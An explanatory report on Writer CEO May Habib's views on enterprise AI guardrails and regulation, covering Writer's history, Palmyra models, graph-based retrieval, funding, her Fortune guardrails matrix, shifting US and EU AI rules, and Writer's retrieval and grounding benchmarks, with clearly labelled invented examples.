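# May Habib on Enterprise AI Guardrails and Regulation

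## Who is May Habib, and what does Writer sell?

May Habib is the chief executive of Writer, a San Francisco company that sells generative AI (software that produces text and other content on request) to large businesses. She founded it in 2020 with Waseem AlShikh, its chief technology officer. Since about 2023, Habib has argued in essays, interviews and conference talks that businesses need guardrails around AI, meaning technical checks, rules and policies that limit what a system may take in, produce or do.

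Habib's opinion on AI guardrails and regulation matters more than most software executives' because many of Writer's customers are regulated. *This Founder Bet Against the ChatGPT Hype* (Sheridan, 2026) names the health insurer Cigna, the drug maker AstraZeneca, the insurer Prudential and the investment company Vanguard among roughly 300 customers, and Writer's own list from 2024 includes Ally Bank. A bank that sends a customer a wrong statement about a loan is responsible for it, whether a clerk or a machine wrote it. Habib told This Week in Fintech that the product to beat in financial services is "the precision of a cell in a spreadsheet". According to Sheridan, she bet that large organisations would adopt AI for its governance, security and fit with existing systems rather than its novelty.

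### From translation to house style

Habib was her family's only English speaker and often interpreted for them. Observer's *How Writer CEO May Habib Transforms Language Tech Into Enterprise A.I* (2026) traces her interest in language technology to that role. She studied economics at Harvard, and her first jobs were in finance. According to *Writer* (Yuan and Sundar, 2025), she worked at the investment bank Lehman Brothers from June 2007 to February 2009 and then, until January 2013, at Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company. There she worked on semiconductor investments and researched the chip designer NVIDIA. Habib says in a biography on Founder Lodge that she was the first employee on the fund's technology investment team.

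Habib met AlShikh by writing to him on Twitter about his work on statistical machine translation, in which software learns to translate from patterns in existing translations. Observer dates this to 2011, while Yuan and Sundar date it to 2013. Habib and AlShikh founded Qordoba in 2013 to translate textbooks, legal documents, apps and websites. By 2014, its clients included LinkedIn, HSBC and SAP.

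A contract with Visa shaped the business. *WORKING AI* (Shrivastava and Schwab, 2025) describes the 2016 meeting that led to it. Visa wanted to launch a digital payment product in more than 40 languages, but it had only worked with human translators and could not see how Qordoba's software would connect to its own. Habib drew the process on a whiteboard. When the discussion exposed a gap, the founders went home and built a link to GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Visa signed for $126,000. Habib said of the episode that "you're selling a different way of doing things", and she still presents AI to customers as a change in how they work as much as a software purchase.

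Qordoba eventually reached 50 customers and raised $23 million in all. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017. The founders thought that if it could translate French into English, it might also rewrite a company's off-brand prose to fit the brand, so in 2020 they converted Qordoba into Writer. An early profile, American Express' *May Habib*, describes the product as an assistant that helped everyone at a company write with the same style, terminology and brand voice.

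Customers were wary of anything more ambitious. According to Yuan and Sundar, Habib removed a slide about future "AI writing" from the sales presentation because she feared it would scare buyers away. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, buyers began to ask for AI writing.

### The working parts, in one example

Writer's product now has several layers, which can be explained with an example from Habib. In Madrona's *How Writer CEO May Habib Is Making GenAI Work For the Enterprise*, an interview from about spring 2024, she described a digital assistant for nurses. A question about one patient may involve ten years of medical history, policies, best practice, government rules on treatment and the drug makers' information on everything the patient takes.

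The core of such an assistant is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. If a nurse asks whether the patient can take a new painkiller, the model composes its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure doesn't include checking facts. If the reply calls the painkiller safe and no evidence supports that, the reply is a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact and that reads as fluently as a correct answer.

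Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. In the common version, software cuts the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Habib told Madrona that this works for an application with about 50 documents but fails on the nurse's question. Cutting can strip a passage of its context. For example, the patient's prescription may be in one document and the warning about combining it with painkillers in another. Writer therefore sells graph-based retrieval, which stores facts and the links between them, so that a search can go from the patient to the prescription to the warning. If the customer doesn't already have these links, a separate LLM builds them.

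The model may still misread good documents, which is one reason to use guardrails. A guardrail might be a check that blocks any dose without a source in the patient's record, or one that removes the patient's name before text leaves the hospital. Habib also uses "guardrail" for contractual and organisational duties, such as a supplier's promise never to train its models on the hospital's data.

So far the assistant only answers questions. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, to reach a goal. To prepare a patient's discharge, an agent might read the record, compare the prescriptions, draft the instructions and book a follow-up appointment. A hallucination in the second step can become a wrong instruction in the third without anyone reading it in between, so an agent's guardrails have to cover its actions as well as its words.

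The supplier of all this does not have to build the model itself. It can start with an open-weight model, whose parameters (the internal values set during training) anyone can download, though the training data may not be disclosed. One example is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the model's licence permits commercial use and that Z.ai has not disclosed the training data. A supplier can then adapt such a model to particular tasks or behaviour through further training, called post-training. For the nurses, that could mean training on thousands of good answers until the model reliably cites the record and declines to guess.

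### From writing assistant to agent platform

Writer launched its own models, the Palmyra family, in 2022. Habib told Madrona that Writer built them partly because a company that rents its model cannot guarantee accuracy, cost or uptime. She added that customers with sensitive data did not want that data to leave their own cloud systems, so Writer needed a model small enough to run there. Habib said she was glad to have ignored people who advised the company against building models.

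Writer also had a defensive motive for selling to large companies. Habib recalled that, around the time of ChatGPT's release, Writer's leaders sent staff and investors a memo predicting that high-quality consumer AI would be free and that Microsoft would take the market for personal productivity. Large companies with strict security needs seemed like a market a start-up could keep. By September 2023 Habib was describing Writer's models as "auditable, inspectable, and hostable", qualities that compliance departments ask about. MergerLinks' *ICONIQ Growth led the $100m Series B round in Writer* (2023) reproduces the statement.

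In June 2024 Writer added AI Studio, a set of tools customers use to build their own applications, some without writing code. By then the company was calling itself "full stack", meaning that it provides the models, the retrieval, the guardrails and the building tools. Runtime's *Writer's May Habib* also reports this label. In April 2025 Writer introduced AI HQ, where business staff and programmers build and manage agents together, with more than 100 ready-made agents to start from. In November 2025 it merged its chatbot and an earlier agent into Writer Agent, as SiliconANGLE's *Writer upgrades agentic AI capabilities with new AI agent for enterprise work* (2025) reported.

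Habib said in the Madrona interview that Writer had built its Palmyra models "from scratch" rather than adapting open-source ones. But on August 13, 2026, Writer released a new flagship model, Palmyra X6, which it said it had post-trained on top of GLM 5.2. With the same release, Writer opened Writer Agent to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and to models that customers bring from their own cloud providers. Habib once said Writer had to own every layer of what it sells, but it no longer does. More of the value now lies in what Writer calls the harness, which The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6* describes as the layer that decides how an agent carries out each request.

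Writer aimed that release at marketing and revenue teams, close to where the company began. SiliconANGLE's *Writer launches major agentic AI improvements with Palmyra X6 flagship model* (2026) lists "governance tools" that let administrators see who uses which agent workflows, manage who owns them, track performance and cost, and set limits on consumption. These new tools govern use and spending, but none of them checks whether an agent's output is true.

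### Money and customers

Writer has raised money four times under its present name: $5 million in 2020, $21 million in November 2021, $100 million in September 2023 and $200 million in November 2024. These rounds total $326 million, matching the figure in Writer's *Newsroom*. The last round valued the company at $1.9 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Writer reels in $200M for its generative AI toolkit* (2024) put the reported valuation a year earlier at between $500 million and $750 million, so the valuation had at least doubled.

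Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, lists a newer valuation of $1.98 billion, reported in June 2025, but on the same $326 million of funding, which suggests a restatement rather than a new round. Sacra also records an investment of undisclosed size by Salesforce's venture arm in October 2025, though in April 2026 Observer still gave November 2024 as the last time Writer raised money. The $1.9 billion valuation is therefore the latest based on a known round, and it is two years old in a market that has changed a great deal since. It was high even at the time. Sacra calculates it at 40 times annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of active subscriptions, which had grown from $2 million in 2022 to about $47 million in 2024.

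Customer numbers have grown more slowly. Insight Partners says Writer had 150 customers around the time the firm invested, a year before ChatGPT's release. Shrivastava and Schwab counted 300 in spring 2025, and Sheridan gave roughly the same number in March 2026. Growth seems to have come largely from existing customers spending more. Habib told Madrona that Writer's net revenue retention was 209 percent, meaning that a given group of customers was paying about twice what it had paid a year before.

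Writer's customers often pay for modest work. Shrivastava and Schwab mention thousands of product descriptions for L'Oréal, hundreds of answers to frequently asked questions for Uber, and email and social media campaigns for Salesforce. A mistake in a lipstick description is embarrassing but wouldn't injure someone, as a mistake in the nurse's answer could. A bank or insurer on the customer list is evidence that Writer passed that firm's purchasing checks, but not that its software plays any part in lending or treatment decisions.

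Some of Writer's best-known customers also own part of the company. When it announced its 2024 funding round, Writer (2024) named Salesforce, Accenture and Vanguard as both investors and users, and quoted a Salesforce executive who praised the product and said Salesforce was both. These companies do use the software, but their praise is weaker evidence than a disinterested buyer's.

### Habib's public record and commercial interest

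Habib's views appear in several kinds of source. The signed essays are the most considered. Fortune's author page, *May Habib*, lists one on the guardrails that big companies demand from AI suppliers, and Habib has written for the World Economic Forum on trust in AI and on rebuilding companies around agents. Interviews are more numerous and looser, and many of the hosts have a friendly interest in the subject. For example, Madrona is a venture capital firm, and NYSE's *Writer CEO May Habib on How Companies are Using AI Agents* (2026) comes from the stock exchange's own video channel. Conference talks, such as those at HumanX in San Francisco, are similar to the interviews. Press releases quote both Habib and AlShikh, who often speaks for the company on technical matters. Unsigned posts, product pages and research papers give Writer's position, which may differ from Habib's in some details.

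Habib has a large financial stake in whether companies believe her. L'Orient Today reported in about mid-2025 that she owned 15 percent of Writer. At the company's 2024 valuation, that share was worth about $285 million on paper. She tells companies to look for guardrails, models that can run in their own cloud, and retrieval that follows links, which is also a fair description of what Writer has sold. This does not make her advice wrong, but Writer's own figures are not enough to establish whether it is right. The Next Web applied the same caution to the company's claims about cost.

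Her authority also varies with the topic. Habib calls herself "a non-technical person", and when she describes how models behave, she is mostly passing on what AlShikh's engineers have found. She has first-hand knowledge of what large buyers ask for. The Fortune essay draws on more than 100 requests for proposals (RFPs), the documents in which a buyer asks vendors to bid and answer questions about their product.

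## Which AI guardrails does Habib want, and who should set them?

Habib deals most directly with regulation in *I’ve read over 100 AI requests for proposals from major companies*, an essay Fortune published on May 29, 2024. Habib (2024) argues that governments should eventually set common guardrails for AI. Until they do, AI vendors and the companies that buy from them have to supply their own.

### The argument of the Fortune essay

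Habib begins with the risks of generative AI as a large company would see them. Some are technical, such as cyberattacks, improper access to systems and leaks of sensitive data. Others are legal or social, including breaches of copyright and privacy law, biased or toxic output, disinformation, deepfakes and a wider digital divide. She credits governments with "good work" on these problems, citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, a framework for trustworthy AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Union's AI Act and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

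Habib thought these efforts did not yet amount to a common standard. She wrote that responsibility for one "ultimately lies with the government, but we're not there yet", because existing guidelines differed by region and couldn't keep up with the technology. In the meantime, she gave vendors and their customers the job of making AI safe to use. She thought the better customers had already started. They had set up steering committees, and Writer drew on their RFPs for its own trust and safety programmes.

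Habib was right that AI regulation is a patchwork. The law firm White & Case notes that US states have proposed differing definitions of AI, that the UK and Japan have no comprehensive one, and that some rules are statutes while others are executive orders. Several proposed rules apply beyond their own borders, so an international company may have to follow the strictest definition everywhere, a possibility Habib doesn't consider. Her account of Europe was slightly out of date. She wrote that the EU "has proposed" the AI Act, but Euronews had reported the European Parliament's approval of it on March 13, eleven weeks earlier.

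Thomas Siebel, then chief executive of C3 AI, which also sells AI to large businesses, had less faith in regulators than Habib. *Splintered AI regulations could harm pursuit of advancements* (Kell, 2024), which Fortune published four weeks before Habib's essay, reports his views. Siebel doubted that regulators could keep pace with millions of new algorithms, or tell whether an algorithm was safe even if they saw it in advance. He preferred legislation to regulation and wanted chief executives to answer for the safety of the AI their companies create or use. Both say the technology moves faster than its regulators, but Habib concludes that companies should fill in until government catches up, while Siebel's doubts imply that it may never do so.

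### The matrix

Habib arranges 18 guardrails in a matrix with four areas of obligation and three responsible parties: vendors, the enterprises that buy from them, and governments. She works through one guardrail from each area.

| Area | Guardrails | Worked through |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Integrity; provenance (where the data came from); privacy; storage; legal and regulatory compliance | Privacy |
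| Models | Transparency; accuracy; bias; toxicity; misuse | Bias |
| Systems | Security; reliability; customisation; configuration | Reliability |
| Operations | Software development lifecycle; testing and validation; access and other policies, for people and machines; ethics | Ethics |

For each guardrail, Habib recommends listing the main obligations, stating what is at stake, defining what "good" looks like and setting up a way to measure it. She expects the results to differ for vendors, enterprises and governments, but to fit together.

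The matrix has 54 cells, one for each combination of 18 guardrails and three parties. Habib fills in eight, covering four guardrails for an enterprise and a vendor. The enterprise cells contain questions a company should ask itself, and the vendor cells contain wording from RFPs. She follows her own method closely for bias and reliability. For privacy, she asks which data are sensitive and what the consequences of exposing them would be, but not how to measure whether the protection works. For ethics, she doesn't say what is at stake or how to measure success. She names governments as a responsible party but leaves all their cells empty.

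### An invented example: a bank's letters

Suppose a bank wants to buy a tool that drafts letters to customers who are behind on their loans. This example and its figures are invented.

The bank starts with privacy. The sensitive data in its loan system are names, account numbers, incomes and missed payments. They could leak if the tool sent them to the vendor's servers and the vendor kept copies. A leak would expose customers to fraud and the bank to fines. The bank decides that "good" means no account number ever leaves its own systems. It puts Habib's sample question in the RFP, "Do you anonymize, encrypt, and control access to sensitive data?", and the vendor answers yes. To check, the bank runs 1,000 made-up customers through the tool, searches everything that reaches the vendor for their account numbers, and fails the tool if it finds even one.

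Bias is harder to test because there is no leaked number to search for. The bank worries that the letters may treat men and women differently. Following Habib's sample wording, it asks the vendor to describe how it detects and reduces bias and how it tests for fairness over time. For the bank's own test, staff prepare 500 files on male customers and copy each one, changing only the first name to a woman's. They decide beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to two percentage points between the two sets in how often the letters offer a repayment plan.

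The tool offers a plan in 450 of the letters to men (90 percent) and 420 of the letters to women (84 percent). It fails because of this six-point gap, even if every letter is polite and accurate. The bank would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

In both cases the bank learns more from its own tests than from the vendor's answers. The bank chose the two-point tolerance itself, and a rival bank could choose ten. The government cells are empty, but a law could set the limit, or a regulator could demand to see the results.

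### Can purchasing do the work of regulation?

Habib's interim plan is governance by procurement, in which large buyers refuse to sign until a vendor meets their conditions. Her interviews offer some evidence that buyers influence vendors this way, though she is a seller describing her own market. She told This Week in Fintech in March 2025 that anyone selling to the largest companies faces a "huge barrier to entry" in their requirements on data, governance and information security. In Masters of Scale's *How Writer is helping Fortune 500 companies become AI-forward*, a podcast interview from about 2025, she said that Writer's openness about its models, including access to training data and audits for bias and toxicity, helps financial customers get the models through "model risk", the internal review of a model before a firm relies on it.

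The weak point is the RFP answer, which is largely a vendor's own statement, written to win a contract. Habib told Masters of Scale that Commvault, a cybersecurity company, uses Writer's agents to fetch an RFP and draft answers based on its earlier successful bids. Staff verify the draft, and the agents then create the final document and send it to the client. The human check matters, but the draft starts from the wording of winning bids, which may not be accurate or current. The bank in the example might receive an answer about bias testing that an agent had adapted from last year's bid.

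The people affected by the output are also not party to the contract. A woman whose letter doesn't offer a repayment plan doesn't know about the RFP, can't enforce it, and has no other letters to compare with her own. The bank may have little reason to act for her. A data leak loses the bank money and damages its reputation, so its interests mostly match its customers', but a biased letter may not hurt the bank unless someone finds out. Habib's RFPs came from major companies, and a small lender with less bargaining power may have to accept whatever terms a vendor offers.

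The best reply is that a buyer doesn't have to take the answers on trust. A contract can make them binding and give the buyer the right to test the product before purchase and audit it afterwards. A buyer can also ask for outside evidence. Writer (2025), for example, reports certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how a company manages AI. But the certificate covers management processes and wouldn't reveal a six-point gap in a bank's letters.

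Procurement also holds up better than self-regulation when the politics change, because a vendor needs the customer's agreement to drop a rule written into a contract. An expert quoted in Syracuse University's *AI Policy Expert Discusses Changing Regulatory Landscape* (2025) argued that large technology companies had repeatedly shown self-regulation to be ineffective. The expert gave the example of Meta, whose chief executive endorsed AI regulation in September 2023 before the company changed course as the Trump administration was about to take office.

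Habib presents procurement only as a stopgap, and it is therefore a reasonable one when a failure hurts the buyer and the buyer can test for it. Privacy and reliability usually meet both conditions. Bias meets them only if the law, or the fear of exposure, makes unfair treatment expensive for the buyer. Government matters most for bias, and it is the part of the matrix that Habib left blank.

Governments are also large buyers, a role Habib doesn't discuss. According to KQED's September 2024 article *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research, wanted contractors to adopt government standards for potentially discriminatory technology. California has at least moved in this direction. A partisan December 2025 statement from the California Governor's Office, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption,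 not innovation*, listed "innovative new procurement mechanisms" among the projects the governor had ordered.

### Bias and catastrophic risk

Habib had called for regulation more bluntly before the Fortune essay. Connley interviewed her in *From Finance to Tech* for Chief, a membership network for women executives. Habib said that most LLMs learn human biases because they learn from public information that people produced. "Without proper regulation, we'll surely regress on gender equality," she added. The interview is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT and puts Writer's funding at $26 million, so it dates from between November 2022 and September 2023.

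Habib did not tell Connley what proper regulation would contain. She described remedies that a company could adopt by itself. Writer's software encourages gender-neutral language, and its customer Ellevest had changed "working women" to "women in the workforce" in its style guide to avoid dismissing the unpaid work women do at home. Habib called such changes "just the first step" and said companies needed policies to support them. In the bank example, software of this kind could correct the wording of every letter without changing the six-point gap in repayment offers. In the later interview with Masters of Scale, Habib argued for representation on commercial grounds. She said people are less comfortable with a product whose answers come from a point of view unlike their own, so companies that build with their audience in mind will be more successful.

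The guardrails listed in Habib's Fortune essay protect a company and its customers from a product. She includes misuse among the guardrails for models, but she doesn't mention catastrophic risks such as AI causing deaths on a large scale or escaping human control. California legislators were debating catastrophic harm at the time. SB 1047, a bill introduced in February 2024, would have placed duties on developers of the most powerful models and was meant to protect the public from a disaster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes the bill's purpose as guardrails against the "more catastrophic possibilities" that experts had raised.

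Habib's narrower list is defensible. Hanna told KQED that SB 1047 showed legislators focusing too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. The essay's reliance on RFPs also explains much of the list's narrowness. A bank that buys a letter-writing tool has neither the reason nor the means to test whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon, so its RFP is unlikely to raise the subject. But this also means that procurement can't handle catastrophic risk, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the contract and no single buyer would gain much by paying to prevent it.

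In August 2025, Writer stated that it had trained each of its own models with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk". That statement predates Palmyra X6, which Writer built on another company's model.

### What has happened to the rules since 2024

Governments have since cut back or delayed two of the efforts Habib praised. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as a California state senator noted in the Sacramento Bee's *Now that Trump has undone the AI Executive Order, California must lead*. The expert quoted by Syracuse University expected the repeal to undo the few steps the US had taken and to slow the work at NIST. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and *The Impact of the EU AI Act* (Vranesevic Grbic, 2026) warns American lawyers that clients who deploy AI often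 have duties abroad. But the EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) cautioned that there was "no guarantee" the proposed delay would become law, but it did on July 27, 2026. The high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Writer has taken a more specific position on European law than Habib has. Its general counsel, Reynolds (2025), announced in *WRITER signs on to the EU's Code of Practice* on August 1, 2025 that Writer had signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models and supported "balanced and practical rules". Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Writer as a signatory. The Commission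 promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and companies that don't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act also shows what could go in Habib's government cells. It assigns separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them, much like her vendors and enterprises. Writer classes itself as the provider of a "limited risk" platform, and its usage policy sets out extra steps for customers who build high-risk systems with it. The Act classes assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the invented bank would have to take those steps if it went from drafting letters to deciding who gets a loan.

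In the United States, the states and the federal government are still disputing who sets the rules for AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and in September 2025 signed a narrower law, SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to report catastrophic risks and protects employees who blow the whistle. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order meant to limit state regulation of AI. In an interview for Hendrix's *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), the law professor Olivier Sylvain said he expected the order to fail in court. In September 2025, before the order, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that universal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides all state AI laws, was probably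 unnecessary for now.

Washington then began to intervene more. Bhutia, in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, connects Trump's 2026 order on screening models before release to fears about their use in cyberattacks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order's framework as voluntary on paper. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Businesses that relied on them lost access for 19 days, which no vendor's answer about reliability could have prevented.

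Habib claims that guardrails are ultimately government's job, but governments can set them in very different ways. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, wants a non-partisan agency of experts. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, is more concerned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression.

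Habib's preference among these is unknown. Searches found no comment from her on SB 1047 or federal pre-emption, and nothing on the AI Act beyond her brief praise in the Fortune essay. It is unclear whether she has taken a position on SB 53 or the 2026 federal framework. Her complaint about regional inconsistency fits a single federal law and closer agreement among the states equally well, and she does not choose between them in the essay.

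## Do Writer's own models and company data make AI more trustworthy?

Habib's guardrails include data provenance and accuracy, and she has a technical proposal for each. For provenance, she argues that a vendor should build its own models, because otherwise it can't tell customers what data the models were trained on. For accuracy, she argues that a model should answer from the customer's own documents, because it will then hallucinate less. There is decent evidence for using company documents, though most of it comes from Writer. In August 2026, Writer dropped a large part of its argument for building its own models.

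### The case for Palmyra

In March 2025, Runtime asked Habib why Writer took on the expense of building its own models. She called them "the only enterprise grade ones" and gave two main reasons. First, she said so-called open-source models are really only open-weight, so a vendor that uses one can't tell a company like Goldman Sachs or UnitedHealthcare what the model was trained on. Second, she said Writer could decide where to keep customers' data and for how long, in ways the major AI labs could not.

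A bank has good reasons to ask about training data. If a model was trained on pirated books or private medical records, its users may face legal trouble. If it was trained on the questions in a public test, its score on that test means little. But the bank couldn't tell from a list of sources whether a given answer is true, since a model trained on accurate text can still hallucinate. Habib's argument about training data mainly concerns legal risk and accountability.

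Writer's disclosure was partial even for a model it trained itself. It released Palmyra X5, the successor to Palmyra X 004, in April 2025. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked Writer about the model and scored its answers. The center's *Writer Transparency Report* gives Writer credit on 12 of the 20 questions about data. Writer said that X5 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), that 82 percent of the text was in English, and that none of it came from customers. It didn't name its public datasets or the companies that licensed data to it, or break the data down by subject.

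Writer also told Stanford that no third party has access to the training data. This seems to conflict with Habib's remark to Masters of Scale, at about the same time, that access to training data helps financial customers approve Writer's models. Both could be accurate if customers see a description or a sample under contract. Owning a model lets a vendor answer questions about it, but Writer left many unanswered in public.

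Habib went further in the Runtime interview and said, "We invented using synthetic data." Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Taken literally, her claim is wrong. VentureBeat connects Writer's low training costs to research the company published in 2023 on "becoming self-instruct", which introduced criteria for stopping training early. The name refers to Self-Instruct, a method other researchers had published in 2022 for having a language model generate its own training examples. Matan-Paul Shetrit, then Writer's director of product management, made a more modest claim to SiliconANGLE (2025), calling Writer "a leader from very early on" in using synthetic data.

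But Shetrit also said in that interview that Writer had trained X5 entirely on synthetic data. Writer told Stanford that it used a mix of public internet text, licensed data and synthetic data, and mentioned human-written financial reports, healthcare records and legal filings. The account given to Stanford is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and less flattering to Writer. The difference matters to buyers because public and licensed text raise copyright and privacy questions that entirely synthetic data would seem to settle.

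Writer advertised a cost of $1 million for the graphics processors used to train X5. That probably covers only the final training run. According to the Stanford disclosure, X5 took about 25 times as much computing in total, including experiments, as the final run alone.

### Finding two facts that belong together

Vector search, the common form of RAG, compares the list of numbers for the question with the list for each passage. Each list is a vector, and the software often scores a match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

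similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's vector. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts are barely related. The system gives the few highest-scoring passages to the LLM.

The score measures whether a passage is on the right topic, not which fact belongs to which thing. Julien (2025), Writer's director of developer relations, gives the example of a history of Apple in the conference talk *When Vectors Break Down*. Apple introduced the Lisa computer in 1983 and the Macintosh in 1984. If the software splits the text carelessly, the Macintosh ends up in the same passage as the Lisa's date, and the model may say the Macintosh was introduced in 1983.

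Business documents make this worse because so many of them use the same words. Writer's *RAG benchmarking* (2024) describes user manuals for successive versions of a device that repeat the device's name throughout. The passages end up so close together that a similarity search can hardly tell them apart.

Suppose a phone maker's support worker asks, "Does the battery recall affect the X20?" The company and the scores below are invented.

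| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| The X20 battery lasts two days. | 0.91 |
| Customers can return an X20 battery within 30 days. | 0.88 |
| The X10 battery recall has ended. | 0.86 |
| The X20 uses battery pack B7. | 0.84 |
| Recall: B7 packs made before March can overheat. | 0.52 |

The answer depends on the last two passages. A system that fetches only the top three misses both, and the passage about the older X10 may lead the model to reply that the recall is over. Fetching a fourth passage adds the name of the battery pack, but the recall notice still ranks too low to be included because it doesn't mention the X20.

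Writer's graph-based retrieval stores things as nodes and the relations between them as edges before anyone asks a question. One edge would link the X20 to the B7 pack, and another would link the pack to the recall. The search starts at the X20, follows these edges to the recall notice, and gives both passages to the LLM. The model can then answer that X20s with B7 packs made before March are affected.

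Julien described how Writer arrived at this design, though he called his account a sketch of the production system. Writer first used a dedicated graph database, but converting documents became difficult and expensive at scale. It then trained a small model to extract the links and stored them as text records in a conventional search engine. Later it added Fusion-in-Decoder, in which the model processes passages separately and combines them only when it writes the answer. Julien said this reduced hallucinations but gave no figure.

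The graph is only as reliable as its links. If the extraction model links the X20 to the wrong battery pack, the search will follow that link and return a wrong answer with real documents attached.

Since 2024, Writer has offered a partial check on such errors by displaying the smaller questions the system splits a query into and the sources it finds for each. In the example, the support worker might see "Which battery does the X20 use?" and "Is the B7 pack under recall?", each with a snippet of text. If the system had found nothing for the second question, the worker could see that. The display doesn't show how the model got from the snippets to its answer, so someone still has to read the sources.

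### Writer's tests of retrieval and grounding

Writer's main evidence for graph-based retrieval is a test it ran in 2024 on RobustQA, an Amazon benchmark with 50,000 questions in eight subject areas and more than 32 million documents. *Comparative Analysis of Retrieval Systems* (2024) reports an average score of 86.31 for Writer's system. The best of the seven alternatives, which combined the LlamaIndex and Weaviate tools, scored 75.89. A system based on Microsoft's Azure search and GPT-4 scored 72.36, and Amazon's came last with 32.74.

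A lead of more than ten points is large, but the test can't show that the graph produced it, because the systems used different language models as well as different retrieval. A fairer test would change only the retrieval. Writer also ran the comparison itself, and it claimed to have the fastest system even though its own data list another with the same response time of under 0.6 seconds. In July 2025 webAI, a rival vendor that also uses a knowledge graph, reported a score of more than 94 percent on RobustQA, also from its own test. Searches found no independent test of Writer's retrieval.

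If the score is the share of correct answers, as Writer presents it, the winning system still got about one question in seven wrong.

Writer's researchers have been more candid about what happens after retrieval. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) introduced FailSafeQA, a test of 24 models on 220 cases from American companies' annual reports. They gave each model a long extract from a report, so the test didn't involve retrieval. They then varied the question with spelling mistakes, missing words or a layperson's phrasing, and damaged the document with errors like those produced by scanning. A model passed a case for "robustness" only if it answered acceptably every time.

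The researchers also removed the document or swapped it for an irrelevant one. In those cases, the model should have declined to answer and said why. "Context grounding" is the share of cases in which it did so. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Robustness | Declined with wrong document | Declined with no document | Context grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin (Writer) | 83 | 95 | 66 | 80 |
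| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | 85 | 89 | 68 | 79 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 90 | 67 | 51 | 59 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85 | 52 | 43 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 80 | 51 | 22 | 37 |

The most robust model, o3-mini, made things up in 41 percent of the cases where it should have declined. Palmyra-Fin did so in 20 percent, the best result of all 24 models, and failed on robustness in 17 percent. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can fail even with good documents and answer even when its documents are useless. Answering from useless documents may be a bigger problem in practice than the test suggests, because Kamble and colleagues paired questions with irrelevant documents at random. A retrieval system is more likely to return a document that looks right, like the recall notice for the X10.

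The results also weaken the case for building models, because Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, did about as well as Palmyra-Fin. Writer's overall "compliance" score put Palmyra-Fin ahead by 0.81 to 0.80, but the score gave extra weight to declining to answer, where Palmyra-Fin was strongest. Equal weights would put Qwen2.5-32B ahead by 0.82 to 0.81.

Palmyra-Fin's grounding was 83 percent when it answered questions, but fell to 65 percent when it wrote text such as blog posts. Much of what Writer's customers buy is writing. Kamble and colleagues suggested that extracting the facts first and then writing the text might help, but they hadn't tested this.

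### Palmyra X6 and GLM 5.2

Habib's question about training data has applied to Writer itself since August 2026, when the company built Palmyra X6 on Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Unless Z.ai has privately told Writer what GLM 5.2 was trained on, Writer can't tell Goldman Sachs. Some buyers will also care who made the model. James (2026) calls Z.ai a "blacklisted China firm" in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*.

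Writer has explained the change in terms of performance and cost. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) states that developers once often had to run the whole training process to get a strong model, but that post-training an existing one is now often enough. Writer called GLM 5.2 the strongest open-weight model available. Habib told The Next Web that large companies are "absolutely sick of chasing the next benchmark" and want their costs to flatten. Searches found no statement from her that reconciles X6 with her 2025 statements about open-weight models.

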